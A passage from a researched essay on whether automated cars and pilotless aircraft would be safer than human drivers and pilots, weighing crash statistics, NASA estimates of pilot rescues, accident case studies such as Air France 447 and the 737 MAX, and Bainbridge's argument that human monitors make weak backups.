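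Never speeding would also prevent fewer crashes than it might seem. The Camry was travelling near the legal limit, and a machine that obeyed the limit could have slid off the same bend. To avoid that crash, it would have needed to account for the rain, water and tyres. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) argues more generally that self-driving cars must adapt to road conditions and sometimes drive more slowly than a person would.

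PAVE's objection is still partly right, because developers choose how their cars drive, and the 33% applies to a car that copies human choices about risk. IIHS had stated that condition, but many headlines dropped it. PAVE called such estimates "fundamentally speculative", according to Claims Journal's *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study's Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* (2020), while the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a car-industry group, said that even a one-third cut in deaths would be something to be proud of. The 2020 analysis was a forecast based on crashes already more than 12 years old, but road records for self-driving cars now exist. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses such records to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers.

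### Which mistakes would a machine stop making?

Machines don't get drunk, and the gain from this is probably larger than the 10% for incapacitation suggests. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2015 Data* (2020) attributes 10,265 of that year's 35,092 US road deaths, or 29%, to alcohol-impaired driving. The difference is partly because the 29% covers deaths at all hours, while the 10% covers crashes of every severity and leaves out the six hours after midnight. A machine that prevented a third of crashes might therefore prevent more than a third of deaths, but only if people who have been drinking let it drive them home. A driverless taxi carrying a sober passenger does not stop anyone else from driving drunk, and a drunk driver may hit it.

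Software does not get tired either, but fatigue is harder to count. In the same crash survey, NHTSA found that a driver was sleepy or asleep in 3.2% of the cases it attributed to drivers. The researchers classed 7% of drivers as fatigued and 68% as not fatigued, leaving a quarter unclassified. Fatigued drivers were twice as likely to make vehicle control errors. A machine's performance can decline in other ways, for example when a sensor degrades, and the gain from removing tired drivers then depends on whether the machine detects the decline.

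Phones and conversations cannot distract a machine. About 18% of the drivers in the survey were doing something unrelated to driving, most often talking. Pilots get distracted too. In 2011, a medical helicopter ran out of fuel and crashed in Missouri, killing four people, after its pilot missed three chances to notice the low fuel, partly because he was texting. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but this figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

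A machine that is always attentive can still fail to recognize what is in front of it. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. According to Chen and colleagues, the system detected her about six seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown. They also cite experiments in which small additions to a stop sign led an image classifier to read it as a speed limit sign. A human driver would rarely make either mistake. Machines do not get distracted and can look in every direction at once, but they may be worse than people at understanding unusual sights.

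Speeding is different because people often do it on purpose. It appeared in 23% of all crashes in the 2020 analysis, counting only crashes that better perception and sobriety would not have prevented. A machine will speed less if its developer wants it to. Mueller warned that riders will not always get what they prefer, since a passenger in a hurry may want to go faster than is safe. PAVE replied that letting passengers override safety would be inconsistent with its members' goals and practices. That reply describes intentions, which competition for customers could change.

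How much misjudgement a machine would prevent depends on what has to be judged. Aircraft systems measure position and altitude directly, which should protect them from some human illusions. In November 2013 the crew of a Boeing 747 cargo jet landed at the wrong airport in Kansas at night after mistaking it for their destination. In 1989 another 747 crew, approaching Kuala Lumpur, heard "descend two four zero zero" as "descend to four zero zero". They flew into a hillside, and all four people on board died. Sending the instruction digitally would have removed that ambiguity without replacing the pilots.

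Judging what other people will do is harder for a machine. The Uber car also failed to predict that Herzberg would cross in front of it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to almost four times as high.

Wrong decisions under pressure are the hardest category to assess. Some come from overconfidence or reluctance to turn back. In March 2013, a police helicopter pilot on a night rescue flight in Alaska, who was not current in instrument flying, continued into worsening weather and became disoriented. He and two others died. Wilson reports that about 95% of US accidents in 2012 in which private pilots flying by sight entered such weather were fatal, compared with less than 18% of private flying accidents overall. A machine has no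 pride or fear of disappointing anyone, and its designers can set a weather limit it never exceeds. It should also be better in emergencies with a known correct response, such as braking for an obstacle it has already recognised. In an emergency nobody planned for, it may have no suitable response and could do worse than a frightened person.

### Why error matters more on the road than in airliners

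Road crashes kill more than 36,000 people a year in the United States, according to *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), a statement from GHSA, the association of state road-safety offices. The total is large because Americans drive around three trillion miles a year, but deaths are rare per mile driven. In 2015 there were 1.12 deaths for every 100 million miles, or one in about 89 million miles.

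Airliners are far safer than cars. The list of crashes used above to estimate how many were deliberate implies about one fatal crash per 19 million flights and about 207 deaths a year worldwide. Both figures are slight underestimates because the list is incomplete. The same number of people die on American roads in a little over two days.

Airlines already remove much of the harm from error by other means. Wilson's examples are checklists, cross-checks between pilots and a ban on distractions at critical stages of flight. Airlines expect pilots to make mistakes and use these measures to catch them in time. Most motorists have no colleague to check them and no employer to test whether they are sober or rested. A machine that replaces a motorist therefore has much more error left to remove than one that replaces an airline crew.

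By a rough calculation, driverless cars that prevented a third of US road deaths would save about 12,000 lives a year, before counting any harm they added. The estimate for airliners excludes the Germanwings deaths, which belong in d, and assumes that pilots' errors account for 80% of the rest and that a machine would avoid half of those. On these assumptions, a machine would save about 80 lives a year worldwide, or about 90 with Germanwings, the confirmed deliberate crash, added back. One extra crash every 20 months that killed 150 people would cancel this gain, whether it happened because no pilot was there to prevent it or because the machine failed.

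## How often do pilots rescue a flight that automation would have lost?

Nobody systematically counts the crashes that pilots prevent, so researchers have to estimate s from indirect evidence.

### What safety data leave out

Jon Holbrook, co-author of the NASA poster on human error, has long argued that the lack of data on pilots' successes distorts decisions about automation. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) compares this lack of data to a problem from the Second World War. Allied planners mapped the bullet holes on returning aircraft and meant to armour the places with the most holes. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that aircraft hit elsewhere had not come back, so the armour belonged where the returning aircraft had no holes. Aviation has the opposite gap, because investigators rarely study flights that land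 safely.

Accident data also accumulate slowly. When fatal accidents happen about once in ten million flights, a new safety measure can take up to six years to show an effect in the statistics.

Holbrook's team looked for the missing data in interviews and flight recorders. They asked 21 airline pilots, between flights at a US airport, to describe something unexpected that had happened on an ordinary trip. The pilots described checking whether they had enough fuel for a possible delay, listening to other crews on the radio for signs of trouble, and preparing an alternative plan before they needed one. The team also questioned 12 tower controllers, who saw adapting to small disturbances as "what they get paid to do". Ten of them said they made such adjustments at least once in every session at their post. All 12 had filed safety reports, but none had focused a report on what went right.

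The team trained a program on recorder data from 500 approaches that were too fast at 1,000 feet and 500 that were not. They then searched the normal approaches for flights that had been on course to be too fast until something changed. On one flight, the selected speed was unusually high, and the risk of being too fast fell sharply when that speed came down.

A recorder cannot show why the speed was high. The crew may have set it by mistake and then corrected their own error, or a controller may have asked for it, in which case a machine would have received the same request and could also have slowed down later. The interviewers did not ask pilots how often their examples occurred. The study is good evidence that crews adjust all the time, but it does not give a value for s.

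### The NASA calculation

Another NASA researcher, Barshi, quantifies the argument in *Why Didn't They Just Follow the Procedure?* (2025), a set of webinar slides. He uses Boeing's figures of 244 million departures and 388 accidents for jets worldwide from 2007 to 2016. Using the upper end of the familiar 70 to 80% range for human error, he attributes 310 of the accidents to it. He then assumes that crews managed an aircraft malfunction on 20% of the flights without an accident. For further explanation, he refers to Holbrook's *Exploring Methods to Collect and Analyze Data on Human Contributions* (2021).

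| | Accidents | Flights without an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Human error (accidents) or a malfunction the crew managed (other flights) | 310 | 48.8 million |
| Neither | 78 | 195.2 million |
| Total | 388 | 244.0 million |

Pilots managed about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident involving human error (48.8 million malfunctions divided by 310 accidents). Barshi concludes that pilots "produce safety far more often than they reduce it".

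The ratio also shows how reliable a machine would have to be to match pilots. Suppose that pilotless aircraft had flown the same 244 million flights and avoided all 310 human-error accidents. They would still have met the 48.8 million malfunctions. If more than 310 of those malfunctions, or about one in 157,000, had led to a crash, there would have been more accidents than with pilots. A machine that handled 99.999% of them would have crashed 488 times.

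A machine is unlikely to avoid every human-error accident. If it avoided a share p of them and crashed on a fraction f of the malfunction flights, it would come out ahead only if

f < 310p / 48.8 million

If p is one half, the limit is about one in 315,000. The formula leaves out n, the machine's own failures, and including them would lower the limit further.

Counting deaths instead of accidents would probably also make the test harder. Most of the 388 accidents were probably not fatal, since the list used above to count deliberate crashes has only 23 fatal accidents in 12 years. Losing a flight because a machine could not handle a malfunction might well kill more people than the average accident on Boeing's list, which includes accidents that damaged the aircraft but killed no one.

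### How many malfunctions need a rescue?

The test is also too strict because managing a malfunction usually takes much less than a rescue. Holbrook and colleagues write that crews recover seamlessly in most cases. If a pump fails and a spare takes over, the crew may only have to read a checklist and press a switch, which a computer could also do. A machine could therefore handle nearly all of the 48.8 million flights, but that would not show that it could handle the few dangerous ones.

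The 20% comes from the Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint body of regulators and industry that studied how crews use cockpit systems. Barry Butler, president of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, links the figure in *Aviation Week Op-Ed* to Line Operations Safety Audits, in which trained observers ride in the cockpit on normal flights. The group had observers' data from more than 9,000 flights, all made before its September 2013 report and at airlines that had let observers on board. But the NASA calculation applies the rate to every jet flight in the world over ten years. The rate also doesn't measure how many of the malfunctions were dangerous.

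According to Claims Journal (2013), the working group found that pilots have greater difficulty with malfunctions of automated systems, and it was particularly concerned about failures that no checklist fully covers. Humans are supposed to have the advantage over machines in those cases. AIN's *Flight Deck Automation Group Publishes Recommendations* (2013) reported that the group wanted a deeper study of how pilots handle malfunctions.

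The result of the test therefore depends on how many malfunctions would destroy the aircraft without skilled handling. Nobody knows that number, so the shares in the first column below are invented. The last column shows how many of these malfunctions a machine could fail to handle without having more accidents than pilots do, if it avoided all 310 human-error accidents.

| Share of malfunctions that are dangerous | Dangerous flights, 2007–2016 | Average frequency | Losses at break-even |
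|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 13 a day | 1 in 157 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 9 a week | 1 in 16 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 488 | 1 a week | Nearly 2 in 3 |

The NASA figures are compatible with both 13 dangerous malfunctions a day and one a week. At the higher rate, a machine would have to be extremely good to replace pilots, while at the lower rate it could fail to handle most of the malfunctions and still cause no more accidents than crews do now.

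Barshi calls his estimate conservative and offers a larger one. He divides the number of flights without an accident by the number of accidents, and credits human capabilities with keeping flights safe 628,865 times for each accident that a human limitation contributes to. But nearly all of those flights also had an autopilot, so the same division would give the autopilot just as much credit.

### Fourteen accidents with good outcomes

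Individual accidents give a better idea of what a rescue involves. In *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (2023), a report sponsored by the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj reviewed 92 publications and analysed 14 airliner accidents between 1988 and 2018 that ended better than might have been expected. They found the accidents mainly in an FAA database of lessons learned and among the winners of a pilots' union award for airmanship.

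For each accident, the researchers read the investigators' reports, interviews and other accounts and listed what the crew did beyond routine flying and following checklists. They then separated actions where the pilots changed a known procedure to fit the circumstances from those where the pilots had no procedure and had to work out a solution. Two researchers checked each other's classifications.

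In 1988, a TACA Boeing 737 lost both engines in heavy rain and hail, and its crew had to improvise. The pilots first aimed for a canal, but at about 1,500 feet the first officer saw a grass levee beside it. The captain used a sideslip, a manoeuvre rarely used in an airliner of that size, to slow down and line up with the levee. All 45 people on board survived the landing.

The best-known case in the report is United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10 that lost all three of its hydraulic systems in 1989. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had considered this so unlikely that no procedure existed for it. The crew steered by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines, and 185 of the 296 people on board survived a crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa. No autopilot of the time could have done this. Six years later, NASA landed an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, with a computer controlling its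 path through engine thrust alone. The system never entered airline service, but it shows that better software can reduce how often a flight needs a pilot to save it.

Sarter and colleagues conclude that aircraft will need human pilots for the foreseeable future. Their method could hardly have produced a different result, because they chose accidents in which pilots had done well and left the crews' errors out of the analysis. For example, US investigators found that the crew of Aloha Airlines Flight 243, whose roof tore off in 1988, had apparently not considered the right checklist and descended faster than it advised. The sample is biased in the opposite direction from the accident statistics Holbrook criticizes.

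A separate, more balanced comparison in the report sets three of the successful flights beside two others that also lost power from both engines. On TransAsia Airways Flight 235, in 2015, a fault cut power to one engine shortly after take-off, and the crew shut down the other, which was working. The crash killed 43 of the 58 people on board. A machine that kept the good engine running might have saved them. The malfunction flights that machines would lose therefore have to be weighed against those that pilots lose now.

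In half of the 14 accidents, additional pilots who happened to be on the flight also helped the crew. The captain of Flight 232 put luck first among the reasons so many people survived.

Fourteen accidents in 30 years is about one every 26 months, close to the one crash every 20 months that would cancel the gain from replacing airline pilots. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the list omits some obvious candidates and includes some doubtful ones. It leaves out US Airways Flight 1549 and a Russian airliner that landed in a field in 2019, which the researchers excluded because no official report was available. It includes single-engine failures, which crews practise in simulators and a machine might handle well. Still, the list suggests that s could be large enough to matter even if dangerous malfunctions are very rare.

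### US Airways Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board flew into a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost nearly all their thrust, and the crew had about three and a half minutes before the plane came down. The checklist for losing both engines assumed a failure at cruising height, and the crew had time for only part of it. Captain Chesley Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, before the checklist told him to, which kept the flight computers fully powered. He considered two airports but chose to land on the Hudson River, where boats could reach the passengers quickly.

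In 2009, an autopilot could follow a path, but no airliner carried a system that could decide where to land without engine power. The A320's computers still helped by keeping the aircraft from stalling as it slowed down over the water.

The NTSB had pilots repeat the flight in simulators. When they turned towards an airport immediately, they reached a runway in eight of 15 attempts. One pilot crashed after waiting 35 seconds to allow for the time a real crew would need to recognise the problem and decide what to do. A modern automated system might start the turn almost at once, and equipment on some small aircraft can already steer a glide towards a runway within reach.

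Turning back would still have been risky, since seven of the 15 attempts failed and the airport lies in a crowded city. To match Sullenberger, a program would have to determine that the engines would not recover, consider landing on a river, and choose it over a runway that the aircraft might not reach. The automatic emergency landing systems now fitted to some small aircraft look for a runway. Engineers could write the extra rules today, but they know to write them because of Flight 1549, and an emergency that nobody has anticipated would be a harder test for a machine.

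### Qantas Flight 32

The Qantas crew had much more time. On 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board was climbing out of Singapore when a turbine disc broke loose in one of its four engines. According to Sarter and colleagues, the debris damaged the wing, the fuel system and the controls of another engine, and disabled one hydraulic system and the antilock brakes. The pilots decided to circle near the airport while they worked out what was wrong.

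On an Airbus, a central display lists faults and the steps for dealing with them. The crew worked through procedures for more than 50 faults, which took about 50 minutes even with five pilots in the cockpit, two of them checking their colleagues. One procedure called for moving fuel from the heavier, undamaged wing to the lighter one. But the second officer had gone into the cabin and seen fuel leaking from the lighter wing, so the crew refused. The landing-distance software gave no answer until the crew, who knew the runway was dry, removed the wet-runway setting. It then calculated that they could stop with 330 feet to spare.

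The autopilot disconnected twice on the approach, the second time at about 800 feet, and the captain landed by hand. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway. Nobody was hurt.

Without pilots, the automation of 2010 would probably have lost this flight. A computer following the displayed instructions literally would have pumped fuel into a leaking wing. The autopilot would then have disconnected at 800 feet with nobody to take over.

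A system built today could do some of the work better than the crew. It could run the checklists in far less than 50 minutes and recalculate the landing distance for any combination of faults its designers had modelled. Detecting the damage would be harder, because in 2023 Sarter and colleagues knew of no technology for inspecting an aircraft's structure in flight. A camera with image-recognition software could probably detect a large fuel leak, however.

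The system would also need permission to ignore its own procedures. If it could do that whenever it detected signs of unusual damage, a bad sensor might cause it to ignore a correct procedure. The crew faced the same risk, but they could see the wing directly and had time to discuss what the damage meant.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The malfunction on the 737 MAX was in MCAS, software Boeing had added to push the nose down automatically when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

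On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Bali to Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high, so the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain switched off the electric motor that moved the tail surface, and the crew adjusted the surface by hand for the rest of the flight. An off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit. In their report to maintenance staff, the crew listed several warnings but did not mention switching off the motor, which had solved the problem.

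The next morning, a different crew took off in the same aircraft. The captain countered the software more than 20 times and then handed over to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The second crew had no usable record of how the first crew had succeeded, which is the gap Holbrook describes.

Even then, better automation could have prevented the accident by simply comparing the two sensors and switching itself off when they disagreed. Boeing's corrected software, which the FAA approved in 2020, does this and pushes the nose down only once per event. Comparing sensors does not remove every such fault. In 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 that compared three sources of the same measurement still pitched down twice, injuring 119 people, because its software mishandled an unusual pattern of errors. According to Sarter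 and colleagues, the captain responded faster to the second dive because he was flying by hand after the autopilot disconnected.

A pilotless aircraft with the original MCAS would presumably have crashed on the first Lion Air flight too, but Boeing might not have used that design in an aircraft without pilots. The company assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted movement of the tail within about four seconds, which helped make relying on a single sensor seem acceptable. Some malfunctions that crews manage today exist partly because designers expect a crew to manage them. Rates from piloted aircraft, such as the 20%, may therefore overstate how often a well-designed pilotless aircraft would have dangerous faults.

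Pilots also let airlines keep flying while engineers correct a software or database error, because an airline can tell its crews how to work around it. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told 737 MAX pilots how to cut off the motor that the software used to push the nose down. In March 2019, the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX did this, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. They restored power to the motor, the software pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. With a pilotless fleet, the FAA would have had to either ground the aircraft or let them fly with a known fault. Grounding them after the Lion Air crash would have saved those 157 people.

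## Why is a person who only monitors a weak backup?

A pilot or driver can rescue a machine only if they are ready when it fails, and automation tends to make people less ready. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the University College London psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, gave the classic explanation. She wrote mainly about industrial plants but took some of her examples from cockpits.

### Bainbridge's argument

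Engineers often automate a job because they regard the operator as unreliable. They can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so the operator keeps the rest. The operator also has to check that the machine is working and take over when it is not.

Taking over is harder for someone who has only been watching. Manual skills fade without practice, so a former expert may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of how the system behaves fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Yet a takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal work.

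The operator also needs to know what the system is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over in seconds must act without that knowledge.

Checking the machine is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can watch instead, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person cannot check those decisions as the computer makes them, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

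These problems get worse as the machine improves, because a machine that rarely fails gives its operator little practice. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

She did not conclude that people should be removed from these systems. She wrote that a system should shut itself down if it can do so simply and with little loss. An aircraft in flight cannot do that, so a person or a machine has to stabilise it. She thought a reliable automatic response was essential for failures that develop within seconds. If engineers could not build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the system.

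### What the experiments found

The half-hour limit comes from Norman Mackworth, who studied attention for the British air force in the 1940s because radar operators were missing signals. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed roughly one double step in six during the first half-hour of a two-hour session, and about one in four after that.

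People can also trust a reliable machine too much. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers fly a simple simulator while software watched the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. The volunteers caught about a third of the missed faults when the software was consistently reliable, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers who only watched the gauges did well in both conditions, so consistent reliability was a problem only for people who had other work to do. Bainbridge had already warned against making computers fail more often to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the computers.

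People also lose track of a situation when a machine handles it for them. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had volunteers make navigation decisions for a car with a computer's help, then made the computer fail. Those who had left the decisions to the computer understood the situation less well and took longer to decide for themselves. The effect was smaller for volunteers who had kept a part in the decisions.

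The evidence on fading skills only partly supports Bainbridge. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Those who let their minds wander while the automation flew tended to do worse. The pilots may have done better than they would have on an ordinary night flight, because they were in a simulator test and expected something to go wrong.

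### How long does a takeover take?

Most research on takeovers concerns cars. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself while a volunteer reads or plays a game. A warning then sounds, and researchers time how long the volunteer takes to steer or brake.

Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 such studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier results. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) reused their data on 519 average takeover times and 18 variables that influenced them. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone or looking at another task. They were faster if the danger was urgent, if they could hear or feel the warning, or if they had already taken over in the same experiment. This last effect suggests that real drivers, who may go months without a takeover, could be slower than volunteers.

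Drivers take an average of 2.72 seconds to take back control from an automated car, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, according to the systematic review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025). At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 79 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 575 metres in 19.79 seconds. Because these are averages for groups of drivers, the slowest individuals took longer. The review also notes that times measured in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators, which most of this research uses. The range matters more than the average when a designer decides how much warning to give. To address this, *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) explores adjusting the warning time instead of keeping it fixed.

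A quick takeover isn't necessarily a safe one. A driver can grab the wheel within a second and swerve into a car they hadn't seen. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a study of driving on real roads, cites earlier findings that safety also depends on how well the driver understands the situation. It also points out that many takeovers at Level 2 happen without a warning. In those cases the driver first has to notice the problem, and the standard experiment leaves out the time this takes because it measures reaction time from a warning.

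### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. At 2:10:05, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight computers also dropped the protection that normally keeps an A330 from stalling, or flying at such a steep angle to the air that the wings no longer hold it up.

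The aircraft was still flying normally, and the speed readings were wrong for at most about a minute. But the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected. Nobody identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

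BEA found that the co-pilots had never trained for flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They had to do so for the first time in the dark, in turbulence and with several alarms sounding. The stall warning made matters worse because it stopped when the measured speed became very low and came back when the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose. Bainbridge had advised that automatic systems should "fail obviously". The autopilot's disconnection was obvious enough, but the crew had to work out the cause themselves.

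A program that held the aircraft's angle and engine power steady for a minute would probably have saved the flight, and engineers could have written one in 2009. They had left the problem to the pilots because the autopilot needed a speed reading. BEA studied 13 other flights on which similar Airbus aircraft lost their speed readings while cruising, and all of them landed safely. The monitoring crew is a weak backup here because crews failed once in 14 known attempts at a fairly simple task, which is far too often for an airliner.

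### The Uber crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 had an employee at the wheel whose job was to watch the road and step in. While the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, the employee was looking down, and a television show was streaming on her phone. The NTSB found that she looked down from about six seconds until about one second before the impact. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

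Uber had designed the car assuming that the operator would be attentive. When the software detected an emergency, it waited one second before acting, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one, and it rarely checked the video recordings of its operators.

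The NTSB said that the immediate cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, but it also blamed Uber's weak oversight and its lack of safeguards against operators trusting the software too much. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber relied on a person to make up for the software's known weaknesses by keeping watch, which Mackworth's volunteers could not do well for two hours.

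### Tesla's driver assistance

The largest body of evidence on inattentive drivers comes from NHTSA, which investigated Tesla's Autopilot from 2021 to 2024. Autopilot is a Level 2 system that keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front. NHTSA opened the investigation after Teslas crashed into stopped emergency vehicles. In 16 crashes into emergency or road-maintenance vehicles, Autopilot gave up control on average less than a second before impact, according to agency findings quoted in The Long Tail Pipe's *Tesla Autopilot under US Dept of Transportation scrutiny* (2022). Where video was available, drivers could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact.

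The agency eventually reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into these groups:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard | 211 |
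| The car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road and left it | 145 |
| The driver switched off the automatic steering by accident and the car left the road | 111 |

Thirteen of the 211 frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten seconds in 19. Five seconds is nearly twice the average takeover time in the experiments. Across 135 incidents, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

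The drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks, but NHTSA concluded that these checks were weak compared with how much Autopilot could do, and that the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. When drivers tried to adjust Autopilot's steering, it also resisted them and then switched off, while the cruise control stayed on. This explains the 111 crashes that followed accidental switch-offs. Of the 55 that investigators studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the switch-off, probably before many of the drivers had realised that they had to steer.

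These figures show how supervision fails, but not how often. No one files a report when a driver brakes in time, just as no one does when a pilot prevents an accident. NHTSA also found that Tesla did not know about every crash, because its cars mostly reported those in which airbags or similar devices had gone off. The agency therefore could not tell whether cars using Autopilot crashed more often per mile than cars driven without it.

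Tesla recalled 2.03 million cars in December 2023 and changed the software to give more prominent warnings and to suspend drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. By January 2026 the change had reached 98.8% of the cars, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It is less clear whether the change worked. NHTSA opened an inquiry into it in April 2024, after at least 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. Its testers found no difference in when the warnings began if the cabin camera was covered, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

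Attention has since shifted to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Tesla system that also steers through city streets but is still Level 2. NHTSA is examining nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which glare, dust or similar conditions impaired the cameras. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either didn't detect the poor visibility or didn't warn the driver until immediately before impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla estimated that a later software update might have affected three of the nine. In July 2026, NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that the drivers may not have known the system was beyond its limits or that they were responsible for stepping in.

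A separate inquiry concerns Tesla cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that investigators had 62 complaints by December 2025, and that many drivers in accidents said the car had given no warning. Tesla replies that it has repeatedly told drivers they must be ready to intervene at all times.

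On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators had not confirmed that the system was active, according to *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, 2026). Tesla's manual warns that its camera-based attention check doesn't work when the driver wears sunglasses or the light is poor. The following month, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths based on federal filings, although redactions limit what the public can learn from the filings.

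### Why Google dropped the human takeover

Google met the same problem in 2012, when its self-driving project, which later became Waymo, lent cars that could drive themselves on motorways to employees outside the team. The volunteers promised in writing to pay attention the whole time and knew that cameras were recording them. The company reported in 2015 that one of them had turned round to look for a laptop in the back seat at 65 miles an hour. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that others had put on makeup or fallen asleep. He said that people found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them.

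Google gave up the motorway product and set out to build a car that would never need its passenger to drive. The company published no figures on how often the volunteers stopped paying attention, and the story helps justify the product that Waymo now sells. Still, the volunteers had more reason to stay alert than most car owners, because their employer was filming them.

### Is partial reliance more dangerous than none?

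Many engineers conclude from cases like these that a system that drives most of the time but relies on a person for the rest may be more dangerous than either a person driving alone or a machine that needs nobody. Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. If a system has f dangerous failures per million miles and the supervisor catches a share q of them, f × (1 − q) get through. The figures below are invented.

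| Machine | f | q | Failures that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 100 | 99% | 1.0 |
| Good | 10 | 80% | 2.0 |
| Excellent | 1 | 20% | 0.8 |

The good machine fails a tenth as often as the poor one, but its supervisor misses 20 times as large a share of the failures, so twice as many go uncaught. This example illustrates Bainbridge's argument. The result depends on how fast q falls as the machine improves, which nobody has measured across a full range of real vehicles.

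The arithmetic also limits the conclusion. If the same excellent machine had no supervisor, one failure would get through per million miles instead of 0.8. A supervisor who catches one failure in five is a weak backup, but is still better than no backup unless the supervisor also causes harm. If a is the harm that the supervisor adds, removing the supervisor from an otherwise unchanged machine helps only when

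a > f × q

In the risk balance, *a* equals *e* + *d*, *s* equals *f* × *q*, and *n* is zero because the machine is the same. The 111 accidental switch-offs and the co-pilot's inputs on Flight 447 count toward *a*.

Supervision can also do harm indirectly, if engineers build a weaker machine because they expect somebody to be watching. Uber's one-second delay is an example, as is Boeing's assumption that 737 MAX pilots would correct a faulty system within seconds. The best argument for removing the person is therefore that it forces engineers to build a machine that can work without human backup. That argument doesn't justify removing the driver from a car designed to depend on one.

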